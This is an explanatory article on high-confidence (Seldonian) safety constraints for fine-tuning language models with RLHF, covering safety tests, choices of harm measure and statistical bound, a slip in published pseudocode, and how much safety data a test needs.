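# High-confidence safety constraints in model fine-tuning, and what to do when the candidate model is rejected

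## What a high-confidence safety constraint is, and what happens when no model passes

A high-confidence safety constraint requires a machine-learning procedure to have at most a small probability of returning a model that exceeds a limit on harm. Whoever runs the procedure chooses both the probability and the limit. Developers who fine-tune language models can meet the requirement by testing the new model statistically on data not used to train it. If the model fails, the procedure returns no model, and the developers usually keep using the previous one.

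### Fine-tuning from human preferences

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, to change how it responds. The base model is the model before this training. A chat assistant's base model has usually learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate good answers to instructions. The next stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses. The difference between two responses' scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one to the other. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting far from the base model, because optimizing the score alone tends to make the responses worse.

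A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict whenever someone asks for help with something dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) builds on Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that separates the two judgements. Annotators say which response is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. The first set of answers is used to train the reward model, and the second is used to train a cost model, which gives more harmful responses a higher harm score. Fine-tuning then raises the average reward while trying to keep the average harm score at or below a threshold, τ (tau).

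Safe RLHF tries to keep average harm below τ but cannot guarantee it, because developers see harm scores for only a finite number of prompts during training. The average on those prompts can be below τ even when the true average, over all the prompts users will send, is above it. Safe RLHF does not estimate how likely that is.

### What the constraint promises

The high-confidence version supplies the figure. In symbols:

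Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

In this expression, D is the dataset, alg is the whole procedure from the first handling of the data to the final decision, and alg(D) is its output. The function g is a model's true average harm score minus the threshold τ, so a positive value means too much harm. The constraint requires that the chance of the procedure returning a model whose true average harm exceeds the threshold be at most δ (delta), the failure probability. Many papers confusingly call δ the "confidence level", but the confidence is 1 − δ, or 0.95 when δ is 0.05. An algorithm that satisfies a constraint of this form is called a Seldonian algorithm, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

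The probability in the formula is over possible datasets D. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) points out that D is the only random quantity. If a hundred teams each collected their own dataset from the same population of prompts and ran the same procedure with δ = 0.05, on average no more than five would release a model over the limit, and the constraint doesn't identify which ones.

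The constraint therefore applies to the procedure, not to the probability that one finished model is safe. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues explain why in an earlier preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017). A particular model is either within the limit or over it, so the probability that it is safe is 1 or 0, and nobody knows which. They also considered a constraint on belief, which would accept any model that appears safe from the data with confidence 1 − δ. This fails because a search through many models will turn up some that appear safe by luck, and the chance of ending with an unsafe one can grow to δ times the number of models searched, up to a ceiling of 1.

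Suppose a team's training method is so poor that every model it produces is over the limit. With δ at 0.05, up to one run in twenty can still end in a release, and every released model will be too harmful. The guarantee still holds, because it limits how often a run releases a model that is too harmful, not the share of released models that are too harmful. We therefore can't conclude that a model is 95% likely to be safe because it passed.

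The constraint limits average harm, so a model that meets it can still give harmful responses. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves this for a related measure, showing that the average loss of safety relative to the base model can stay within bounds while the model gets worse on a substantial fraction of safety prompts. The threshold τ sets how much average harm is tolerable, and δ sets how often the procedure may be wrong about whether a model meets that threshold.

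### Split, train, test once

Most Seldonian algorithms reach the guarantee in the same way. They first split the dataset into candidate data and safety data, then use the candidate data to train and choose a single model, the candidate. Almost anything is allowed at this stage, including any optimiser, any settings and any number of discarded attempts.

The third step is the safety test. The candidate responds to the prompts in the safety data, and the cost model scores the responses. The procedure then uses a standard statistical tool, such as Student's t-test or Hoeffding's inequality, to compute from these scores an upper bound on the candidate's true average harm that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound is at or below τ, the procedure returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found (NSF).

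Chittepu and colleagues give a short proof, for language models, that the procedure fails with probability at most δ. The procedure fails only if the candidate's true harm is above τ and the upper bound is at or below τ. In that case, the upper bound is below the true harm, and the bound is constructed so that this happens with probability at most δ.

*A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the UMass Amherst group behind much of this work, points out that the guarantee holds however the candidate is computed, as long as the safety data are not used to compute it, because the argument makes no assumptions about the method. A badly chosen candidate will usually be rejected, but it cannot raise the failure probability above δ. The argument does require that the upper bound be valid and that the safety prompts resemble the prompts users will send later. Chittepu and colleagues assume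 both. An algorithm whose bound holds only approximately, as with the t-test on scores that do not follow a normal distribution, is called "quasi-Seldonian".

The safety test should be run only once, on a single candidate, with data that was not used in fine-tuning, because testing more candidates on the same data makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) illustrates this with a procedure that tests two candidates on the same data and returns one that passes. Each test wrongly passes an unsafe candidate with probability up to δ, so the chance that the procedure returns an unsafe candidate can be as high as 2δ. If twenty candidates are all just over the safety limit, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Fine-tuning compares far more than twenty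 versions of a model, since every update to the weights creates a new one. If the safety prompts were used in that search, it would favour versions that happen to do well on those prompts, and the upper bound calculated from them would no longer be valid.

### Why the procedure must be able to return nothing

An ordinary training run always ends with a model, but a Seldonian one may not, and the reason is clearest when there is very little data.

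Suppose at most 1% of responses may be harmful, δ is 0.05, and the safety data contain fifty prompts. Even if the candidate gives no harmful responses, which is the best possible result, the test cannot justify releasing it. A model whose true rate is slightly above 1% would also get through all fifty prompts without a harmful response about 60% of the time. A procedure that released models after a clean result would therefore release that model in about 60% of its runs, when δ allows at most 5%. Training a different candidate does not help, because the same calculation applies to it. Unless the developers already know of a model that meets the limit, an algorithm that must always return a model cannot satisfy the constraint here.

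A run can fail to produce a passing model because it has too little data or because no model can satisfy the constraints. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language introduction to the framework, gives the example of fairness, where a user might ask for several common definitions that cannot all hold at once. For a language model, the equivalent would be a threshold so strict that no model the training can reach would meet it, so more data would not help.

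NSF is counted among the possible outputs and stipulated not to violate the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues set g(NSF) = 0. (The 2019 paper corrects the 2017 preprint, which reversed the inequality for NSF.) This stipulation makes the substantive assumption that returning nothing does no harm, which is reasonable when there is an existing method to fall back on. Fine-tuning usually has such a fallback, the base model, and Chittepu and colleagues let the practitioner decide whether to revert to it. In the 2019 paper's supplement, Thomas and colleagues concede that some applications force a decision other than NSF, and that the framework may not suit them.

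Because NSF counts as acceptable, an algorithm can satisfy any constraint of this kind by ignoring the data and always returning NSF. Such an algorithm is Seldonian but useless, so satisfying the constraint is not enough to make a design good. Designers also have an objective to maximise, such as helpfulness, on which this algorithm should score badly. Thomas and colleagues therefore describe the designer's job as searching for a Seldonian algorithm that returns NSF less often. Much of the work in the field goes into this search, by making better use of the data or by steering training toward candidates that are likely to pass.

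### From advertising to language models

The idea predates its use on language models. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues used it in reinforcement learning for settings such as choosing which advertisement to show a website visitor. A company doing this already has a policy, meaning a rule for choosing, and is reluctant to adopt a new one that might do worse. The user gives their algorithm a minimum performance level and a δ, and the algorithm returns either a new policy or No Solution Found. It guards only against performance below that minimum.

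The 2017 preprint widened this to any measure of undesirable behaviour that a user can define, and introduced the Seldonian name. Its running example shows why Thomas and colleagues wanted to keep the constraint separate from the training objective. They simulated job applicants from two groups of equal size and fitted an ordinary least-squares line to predict aptitude from résumé quality. Over 10,000 simulated training sets, the predictions favoured one group by an average of 0.67, on a scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3. Even unlimited data would not have removed the gap, because minimising the squared error produces it. A penalty for unfairness can shrink the gap, but someone has to choose its weight, and the right weight depends on facts about the population that the user does not have. A user can state a limit on the gap directly, and the framework shifts the work of meeting that limit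 from the user to the algorithm's designer.

The 2019 paper, in *Science*, added classification and applied the framework to predicting students' grades under fairness limits and to setting insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. In June 2025, Chittepu and colleagues applied it to fine-tuning language models with a method called High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF). The method takes the reward model and cost model from Safe RLHF and adds the split, a deliberately pessimistic constraint during training, and the final safety test.

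Later work has loosened some of these choices. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) blends a safe existing model with a new one and uses data from the safe model to set how far to move toward the new one, so the outcome need not be full acceptance or rejection. Its guarantee also differs, because it limits the expected loss averaged over both the random calibration data and later use. An unlucky dataset may therefore lead to a model over the limit, as long as other datasets offset it. The Seldonian constraint instead limits how often a dataset leads to a model over the limit.

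### A rejection is not a finding of harm

The meaning of NSF ("No Solution Found") has not changed since 2015, and it is still ambiguous. *Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023), a paper on software for building Seldonian algorithms, describes a procedure that returns NSF if the model fails the requirement or if the confidence is insufficient. The output is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which one occurred.

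Under the limit of 1% harmful responses, a candidate that gives forty harmful responses to a thousand safety prompts gets NSF, and so does one that gives none to fifty. The first is almost certainly over the limit. The second showed no harm and may be far safer than the limit requires, but fifty prompts are too few to establish that. Candidates that are within the limit by a small margin (the distance from the true harm rate up to the limit) can also fail, even with a fair amount of data, because the upper bound is always somewhat above the observed average.

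The safety test checks only whether the upper bound on a candidate's harm is within the threshold. Showing that a candidate is too harmful would require a lower bound on its harm that is above the threshold, which the procedure does not calculate. A rejection (NSF) therefore means only that the run did not show the candidate to be safe, and the candidate may still be safe.

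## Choosing the harm measure, the threshold and the statistical test

Before training starts, the developers have to decide what counts as harm, how much of it to accept, and which formula will turn the safety scores into an upper bound on harm. These choices can determine whether the model passes. In an example below, the same 4,000 scores pass the safety test under one standard formula and fail it under another. The developers should therefore fix every choice before anyone sees the safety scores, because computing two bounds and keeping the lower one is in effect taking the test twice.

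### Average harm or the rate of harmful responses

HC-RLHF limits the average harm score. A simpler option is to label each response as harmful or not and limit the rate of harmful ones. UMass' *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial page, shows that this requires no new method. The developers score a harmful response as 1 and any other as 0, then subtract the highest rate they accept from each score. The expected value of the result is g, the true rate of harmful responses minus the limit.

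The average harm score and the rate of harmful responses can lead to different decisions about the same candidate. Suppose 99% of a candidate's responses score −1 and the other 1% score +50. The average is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 50 = −0.49, so the candidate meets a threshold of 0 even though one response in a hundred is extremely harmful. A limit of 0.5% on the rate would exclude it. But the rate doesn't measure severity, so a model that is rude in 1% of its responses gets the same result as one that explains how to build a weapon in 1% of them.

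Tail measures account for both frequency and severity. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the loss, which is the score of one response, from the risk, which summarises the scores over a whole population, for example as an average. Value at risk (VaR) is the score at a chosen percentile, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen worst share. In the example, the worst 5% of responses consists of all the +50s and four times as many −1s, so the CVaR is 9.2. The VaR at the 95th percentile is −1, which does not reflect the severe responses.

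In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model still gives harmful responses when only its average harm score is constrained. They started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. After basic instruction training, it had an average harm score of about 0 and gave safe responses 55% of the time, as judged by their cost model. Safe RLHF with a threshold of −10 raised the safe share to 93%, so about 7% of responses were still harmful even though the target average was well below zero. They then trained versions that constrain the distribution of scores instead of its average. The version weighted like CVaR gave 97% safe responses but had a higher average harm score than Safe RLHF, so comparing averages would have ranked the model with fewer harmful responses as worse.

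That result depends on the same cost model that guided the training. When GPT-4o-mini compared the two models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts from outside the training data, the CVaR version won 29% of the comparisons and lost 25%. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs.

High-confidence bounds exist for tail measures too. Zollo and colleagues compute an upper bound on all percentiles at once and use it to bound VaR or CVaR. They used this method to choose among twenty system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, for a chatbot. Using 3,500 test queries, they required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses had a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. On new data, the system prompt with the best average helpfulness violated this requirement, while the most helpful one that had passed the test met it. The requirement does not limit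 the toxicity of the other 7.5% of responses.

Developers who use a tail measure have to specify whether the worst share is taken over all prompts together or within each prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objective based on the worst fraction of responses to each prompt, whereas a pooled tail concentrates on the prompts that most often draw harmful responses. Tail bounds also rest on less data, since the worst 1% of 4,000 responses is only 40.

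The developers can also use more than one measure, because the 2019 framework of Thomas and colleagues allows several constraints, each with its own δ. For example, a candidate might have to meet limits on both average harm and the harmful rate. Adding the second limit doesn't require a smaller δ for either one, because a candidate that breaks a limit must still pass the test for that limit, which happens with probability at most that limit's δ.

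### What a threshold of zero means

Unlike a rate, a harm score has no natural zero. The cost model in HC-RLHF learns only from the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If 5 were added to every score, the model would fit the human comparisons equally well, but the average would rise by 5 relative to the threshold. Safe RLHF included extra training terms that push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, which helps place zero between them. Chittepu and colleagues left those terms out of HC-RLHF but still treat a response as harmful if it scores above zero. Developers who borrow a threshold τ from a paper should check it against their own cost model, for instance by asking people to label responses that score close to τ.

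Developers can compare the candidate with the base model by having both respond to each safety prompt and subtracting the base model's score from the candidate's. Any constant in the scores cancels. The UMass tutorial shows that, with yes/no labels, the constraint then limits to δ the chance of returning a model with a higher rate of harm than the base model.

A relative limit is only as strict as the base model is safe. If the base is the Qwen model that gave safe responses 55% of the time, the limit would accept a candidate that gives harmful responses nearly half the time.

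### Formulas for the upper bound

No formula can give a useful bound on an average without some assumption about the scores. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) cites a theorem of Bahadur and Savage for this result. Suppose a candidate gives a response that scores a billion on one prompt in a million. Such responses add 1,000 to the true average, but a test on 4,000 prompts will almost never include one. Each formula below needs an assumption that excludes such cases. In all of them, m is the number of safety prompts and Z̄ is the average of their scores.

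**Student's t.** HC-RLHF uses the bound

U = Z̄ + t × s/√m

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution, about 1.28 when δ is 0.1 and m is large. The formula is exact if the average Z̄ follows a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, this is nearly true for large samples of most kinds of score.

The bound can be badly wrong when severe responses are rare and the sample is small. Suppose a candidate scores +50 on 3% of prompts and −1 on the rest. Its true average is +0.53, above the threshold of 0. A test on fifty prompts has a 22% chance of producing no severe responses. Every score is then −1, the standard deviation is zero, and the bound is −1, so the candidate passes. The failure probability is therefore 22%, more than the 10% that δ allows.

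Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that intervals based on the normal approximation collapse in the same way. They simulated language-model evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often.

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues tested several methods of computing 95% lower bounds on performance. They drew samples of between 20 and 2,000 from a distribution with a heavy upper tail. The t-test's error rate was below the permitted 5% and approached it as the samples grew. This does not show that the t-test is reliable for harm scores, which need an upper bound and have a heavy upper tail. A sample that happens to miss that tail has a low average and a low standard deviation, which is harmless for a lower bound but makes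 an upper bound too low.

**Hoeffding's inequality.** If every score lies between known limits a and b, then

U = Z̄ + (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

is valid for any sample size and any shape of distribution. The price is a wide margin. As *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains, the formula in effect assumes the largest variance that the range permits, which would occur if half the scores sat at each end.

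Cost models usually have no built-in score limits, so developers have to set them. Capping high scores is risky because it can lower the average. With a cap of 20, the candidate that scores +50 on 1% of prompts would appear to average −0.79 instead of −0.49. Raising very low scores to a floor is safe because it can only increase the average, and it also narrows the range.

**The exact binomial bound.** For yes/no labels, the number of harmful responses k out of m follows a binomial distribution, so no approximation is necessary. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the rate p at which a model would produce k or fewer harmful responses with probability exactly δ. When k is zero, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/m). For fifty responses, none harmful, and δ = 0.05, it is 5.8%, far above a limit of 1%. The t bound for the same data is zero, so the model would pass any limit.

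Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer the approximate Wilson interval because the exact one tends to be wider than necessary. But the extra width helps a safety guarantee hold. The one-sided Wilson bound for the same fifty responses is about 5.1%, yet a model with a true rate of 5.2% would produce fifty clean responses about 7% of the time, more often than δ allows.

**Empirical Bernstein.** Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that needs a known range, like Hoeffding's, but takes the variance from the data:

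U = Z̄ + s × √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) + (b − a) × 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1))

The range now appears only in the last term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/m rather than 1/√m. With thousands of prompts, that term has little effect, and the margin depends mostly on how much the scores vary.

**Betting.** *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives still tighter bounds for scores with a known range. In a safety test, a bettor starts with one unit of money and bets, one score at a time, that the candidate's average harm is below τ. Each score Z multiplies the money by 1 + λ(τ − Z). The bettor chooses the stake λ before seeing Z and keeps it small enough that the money cannot fall below zero. If the true average is τ or higher, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.1, the candidate therefore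 passes if the money grows tenfold.

In simulations, bounds based on betting clearly outperformed Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds. The outcome of a betting test can depend on the order of the scores, so the developers must fix the order in advance.

### One set of scores, two verdicts

Suppose a candidate's responses to 4,000 safety prompts have an average harm score of −0.30 and a standard deviation of 5. The threshold is 0 and δ is 0.1.

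With Student's t, the margin is 1.28 × 5/√4,000, or about 0.10. The upper bound is −0.20, so the candidate passes. With Hoeffding's inequality and scores between −20 and 20, the margin is 40 × √(ln 10 / 8,000), or about 0.68. The upper bound is +0.38, so the procedure returns No Solution Found.

The candidate is the same in both calculations. Hoeffding's margin allows for a standard deviation of up to 20, half the range, although the observed one is 5. Empirical Bernstein uses the observed value and gives a bound of −0.04, so the candidate narrowly passes without assuming normality. A betting test with a fixed stake of λ = 0.012 would multiply the starting money by roughly a thousand, unless the scores are very skewed.

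The table adds a second case, in which people label the responses to 4,000 prompts and find 20 harmful ones, a rate of 0.5%. The limit is 1% and δ is again 0.1.

| Bound | Assumption, besides independent prompts | Average harm score (threshold 0) | Harmful rate (limit 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | Average is roughly normal | −0.20, passes | 0.64%, passes |
| Hoeffding | Scores have a known range | +0.38, rejected | 2.2%, rejected |
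| Empirical Bernstein | Scores have a known range | −0.04, passes | 0.95%, passes |
| Exact binomial | Labels are yes or no | Does not apply | 0.68%, passes |

The choice of formula matters more here than δ. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the t bound on the harm score from −0.20 to −0.12, while replacing t with Hoeffding moves it to +0.38. For yes/no labels, the exact binomial bound is the obvious choice because it needs no approximation and has a small margin. For harm scores, an empirical Bernstein or betting bound seems a better default than either method in the HC-RLHF paper, provided the developers can justify the score range they assume. The t bound is reasonable with thousands of prompts and no sign of rare, very high scores, but the 10% limit set by δ = 0.1 is then approximate.

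### The proof, and where each assumption enters

An unsafe candidate can pass only if its upper bound U is below g, its true average harm minus τ. This happens with probability at most δ, and the proof takes three steps.

1. Once training ends, the candidate is a fixed model with an unknown value of g. Each safety prompt produces a response and a score. After subtraction of τ, the expected value of each score is g.
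2. The scores are independent, so the chosen formula gives an upper bound U that falls below g with probability at most δ.
3. This holds for every candidate that training might have produced, so it also holds on average over all of them.

The expected score equals g only if the candidate itself wrote the responses. Preference datasets already contain responses, and the pseudocode in the HC-RLHF paper loops over prompt-response pairs, which a reader could easily take for the stored ones. Scoring the stored responses would measure the harm of whatever model wrote them. The candidate should also run with the settings it will have after release, since a different system prompt or level of randomness can change how often it gives harmful responses. The cost model also has to be fixed beforehand. If the developers trained it on the safety prompts, its scores on those prompts may not be typical.

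Independence is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose the 4,000 prompts in the example came from 400 templates with ten paraphrases each, and the candidate responded almost identically to all ten. The test would then have only about 400 independent observations. The t margin would grow from 0.10 to 0.32, the bound would rise to +0.02, and the candidate would fail. Bowyer and colleagues tested a standard correction for such clusters and found that its intervals were still unreliable when the sample was small. When there are enough templates, a simple remedy is to average the scores within each template and treat the 400 averages as the data. The same applies when the candidate gives several responses to one prompt.

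The second step also depends on running only one test, on untouched data, because the lowest of several bounds could fall below g more often than δ allows.

The formula for U adds its own assumption. Chittepu and colleagues state that theirs assumes normally distributed scores. Real harm scores are not normally distributed, so HC-RLHF with the t-test is quasi-Seldonian. In an appendix, they offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative.

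### A missing subtraction in the published algorithm

The pseudocode in the HC-RLHF paper, Algorithm 1, contains a slip in the safety test. It computes the upper bound from the raw harm scores and compares it with 0, which matches the paper's definition of g only when τ = 0.

The paper also considers thresholds of −4, −7, −9 and −12. If τ = −9 and a candidate's true average is −5, the candidate exceeds the limit by 4. With several thousand safety prompts, the upper bound on its raw score will be only slightly above −5. That is below 0, so the test as written would almost always pass the candidate, and the guarantee would fail. With a positive threshold, the test would reject candidates that should pass.

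The fix is to subtract τ from every score or, equivalently, to compare the bound on the raw scores with τ. UMass' tutorial page *Safety Test*, which includes code for this step, correctly compares the bound with 0 because its scores are estimates of g and already include the threshold. HC-RLHF's training constraint uses τ, so a candidate may well satisfy the stricter limit anyway, but the safety test would not check whether it does.

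### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, so a harmful response that the cost model wrongly scores as safe doesn't count against the candidate, and adding more safety data doesn't fix this. The guarantee also holds only for the population of prompts that the safety data represent. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common after release and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

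A small change in the mix of prompts can put a model over the limit even if the model itself hasn't changed. Suppose 1% of prompts are attempts to get around the model's safeguards, with an average harm score of +20, and the rest average −0.5. The overall average is about −0.30, as in the worked example. If the share of such attempts rises to 3%, the average becomes +0.12, which is over the limit.

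Zollo and colleagues observed a violation of this kind. They computed a bound of 0.00078 on a chatbot's median toxicity from ordinary conversations. On prompts written by a red team (people paid to provoke harmful output), the actual median was 0.00083, which exceeded the bound by only 0.00005.

They also developed a correction that uses a classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of prompt is in the new population than in the old one. The method then resamples the old scores to match, with an allowance for errors in those estimates. The corrected bound of 0.0154 held, but it was almost twenty times the true value. The method needs a sample of the new prompts, but not scores for them. Developers with an automatic cost model could often run the candidate on that sample and score the responses directly, so the correction is most useful when scoring requires people.

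Other Seldonian methods prepare for change. Prinster and colleagues mention one that forecasts trends from past data and another that keeps its guarantee when the make-up of the population shifts. Such methods may suit gradual changes in what users ask about.

Deliberate attacks are harder to cover. An attacker keeps rewording a request until one version works, rather than drawing prompts at random. A candidate that responds harmfully to one prompt in ten thousand is well within a 1% limit, but an attacker needs to find only one such prompt. Developers can add a separate constraint on red-team prompts, with its own threshold, but its guarantee covers only attacks drawn from the same population as the red team's.

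## Working out how much safety data the test needs

The allowance for chance in the upper bound shrinks as the number of safety prompts grows. With few prompts, the test rejects many candidates that are within the limit. Before training anything, developers can estimate how often this will happen.

### The chance that a safe candidate passes

Suppose a candidate's true average harm is below the threshold τ by a margin Δ, its scores have standard deviation σ, and the safety data contain m prompts. The observed average varies around the true average from one set of prompts to another, with standard deviation σ/√m, and is roughly normally distributed for large m.

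The t bound adds about z × σ/√m to the observed average, where z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.1, z is 1.28. The candidate therefore passes when its observed average is at least z × σ/√m below τ. Its true average is Δ below τ, so the room for bad luck is Δ − z × σ/√m. Dividing that by σ/√m gives

chance of passing ≈ Φ(Δ√m/σ − z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

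A candidate exactly at the threshold has Δ = 0 and passes with probability Φ(−z) = δ, however much data the test uses. A candidate just inside the limit is safe by the developers' definition, but it passes only slightly more often than δ. Any test that rarely passes candidates just over the limit must also reject most of those just under it.

The table gives the chance of passing for δ = 0.1.

| Candidate's true average | 250 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 4,000 prompts | 16,000 prompts |
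|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the limit by 0.02σ | 5.5% | 2.8% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| Exactly at the limit | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Under by 0.02σ | 17% | 26% | 49% | 89% |
| Under by 0.05σ | 31% | 62% | 97% | over 99% |
| Under by 0.1σ | 62% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

In the earlier example of 4,000 scores, the average was −0.30, the standard deviation 5 and the threshold 0. If the candidate's true average is also −0.30, its margin is 0.06σ, and it would pass about 99% of tests with 4,000 prompts, 73% with 1,000 and 37% with 250. A candidate with a true average of −0.10 would fail about half the time even with 4,000 prompts.

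### From a chance of passing to a number of prompts

Solving the formula for m gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen chance of passing:

m ≈ (z + z′)² × (σ/Δ)²

Here z′ is the standard normal quantile for that chance, which is 1.28 for 90%. With δ = 0.1, the first factor is about 6.6. A candidate with a margin of 0.1σ needs about 660 prompts, and one with a margin of 0.02σ needs about 16,400.

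The amount of data needed depends much more on the margin than on δ. Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the first factor from 6.6 to 13, so a tenfold stricter guarantee requires about twice as much data, whereas halving the margin takes four times as much. A team with a fixed supply of prompts will therefore usually gain more from making the candidate safer than from loosening δ.

Neither σ nor Δ is known before training. The base model's scores on the candidate data give a first estimate of σ, though fine-tuning can change it. For Δ, the developers can pick the smallest margin at which they would regret a rejection, and choose the amount of safety data to match.

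The formula also helps in interpreting published results. Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on resampled datasets of 1,000 examples, with δ = 0.1 and a model of 1.5 billion parameters, and all 30 candidates passed. If the runs count as independent, we can be 95% confident that the chance of passing was above about 90%. By the formula, a 90% chance requires a margin of at least 0.08σ if the test used all 1,000 examples, and a larger margin if it used fewer. The candidates were probably well inside the limit, so we can learn little from the experiment about how often the test rejects candidates closer to it.

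### Counting harmful responses

With yes/no labels, the smallest useful test passes a candidate only if none of its m responses is harmful. To show with 95% confidence that the harmful rate is below 1%, m must be large enough that a model with a rate of exactly 1% would have at most a 5% chance of passing. That means 0.99^m ≤ 0.05, which first holds at m = 299. The required m is roughly inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 responses, all harmless.

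A test of this size often rejects safe candidates. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, gives 299 clean responses with probability 0.995^299, or 22%, so the test rejects it about 78% of the time. Even a model at 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, fails about a quarter of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, a model would need a true rate of about one harmful response in 2,800.

Larger tests can allow a few harmful responses. With 628 prompts, the exact binomial bound stays below 1% if at most two responses are harmful, and the model with a rate of 0.5% passes 39% of the time. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 2,550 prompts, with up to 17 harmful responses allowed. Reliably recognising a model at half the limit therefore takes more than eight times as many prompts as the smallest test that can certify the limit.

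The general formula gives a lower figure here, about 1,700 prompts, because it uses the standard deviation for a model with a 0.5% rate. The exact test has to guard against a model with a 1% rate, whose results vary more. For rare events, developers should calculate the sample size directly from binomial probabilities.

Hoeffding's inequality needs far more data. If 0.5% of responses turn out harmful, it needs about 60,000 prompts to put the upper bound at 1% with 95% confidence. With no harmful responses, it still needs about 15,000, fifty times as many as the exact bound. It also needs more data for harm scores. For the candidate averaging −0.30, with scores between −20 and 20, an even chance of passing requires about 460 prompts with the t bound and about 20,500 with Hoeffding's.

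### What happened when researchers varied the amount of data

The most direct evidence on data size comes from small problems, where researchers can afford to repeat the whole procedure hundreds of times.

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues used Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They set the minimum performance at an estimate of the initial policy's performance and δ at 0.05. Each data point was one trajectory, a complete attempt at the task. The algorithm used a fifth of the trajectories to find a candidate and the rest to test it. They ran the experiment 100 times at each data size.

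They compared three bounds: a concentration inequality that makes no assumption about the distribution's shape, the t-test, and a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The assumption-free bound never led to a change of policy with 50 trajectories, but it produced improvements with 900, or with 400 when the search for a candidate stayed near the initial policy. The t-test needed less data, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three led to an optimal policy.

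These counts don't apply to language models. Because the Mountain Car data came from the old policy, the algorithm had to reweight each trajectory by how likely the new policy was to produce it, which makes the estimates much noisier. A candidate language model can answer the safety prompts itself, so its scores need no reweighting.

The gap between bounds can be much wider. In the 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues simulated job applicants and required the difference in average prediction error between the two groups to be at most 0.1, with δ = 0.05. They ran each method 2,000 times at each data size. The version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 500,000 applicants to return a solution in more than half of its runs, while the version with the t-test needed about 1,500. Both kept their error rates below 5%, so on this problem the approximate bound used over 99% less data without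 breaking the guarantee. It would be less reliable with the rare severe scores described earlier.

The same preprint applied the framework to insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes. Two settings determine each dose, and a doctor proposes a range for both. The algorithm searches for a narrower range that controls blood sugar better, and may return one only with high confidence that dangerously low blood sugar will not become more common. Thomas and colleagues fixed 27 narrower ranges in advance and tested all of them on all the data. To allow for the repeated testing, they divided δ = 0.05 by 28, giving one share to each narrower range and one to the doctor's original.

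Over 200 trials, the algorithm returned its first solutions with about a month of data. It returned them frequently with 100 to 150 days, and almost always with 180. None of these solutions made low blood sugar more common. An otherwise identical algorithm without the constraint always returned a range, and from about 75 days onward at least 95% of its choices were safe too. The guarantee therefore required roughly 25 to 75 extra days of data. During that time, the algorithm often kept the doctor's range although a safe alternative was available.

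The Seldonian Toolkit's later tutorial, *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, repeats the idea with a different simulator and virtual patient. It uses a single candidate, half the data for the test, and δ = 0.05. In 100 trials, the algorithm first returned solutions with about 15 days of data, but it needed about 1,000 days to return one in every trial.

The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the number of days the test could use explains part of the gap. A day's data can be used to test a narrower range only if that day's settings fell inside it. The tutorial's ranges cover a third of the original, so 15 days leave two or three for the test, and 1,000 leave about 170. A t bound from two or three days is not very reliable, even though no returned range was unsafe in these trials. In the 2017 study, each range covered a quarter of the original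 and the test used all the data, so 180 days left about 45.

The formula predicts the large gap between the amount of data that first yields a solution and the amount that yields one reliably. With δ = 0.05 and a fixed margin, a 99% chance of passing takes about 24 times as much data as a 20% chance. In practice the margin also changes, because more data usually gives a better candidate.

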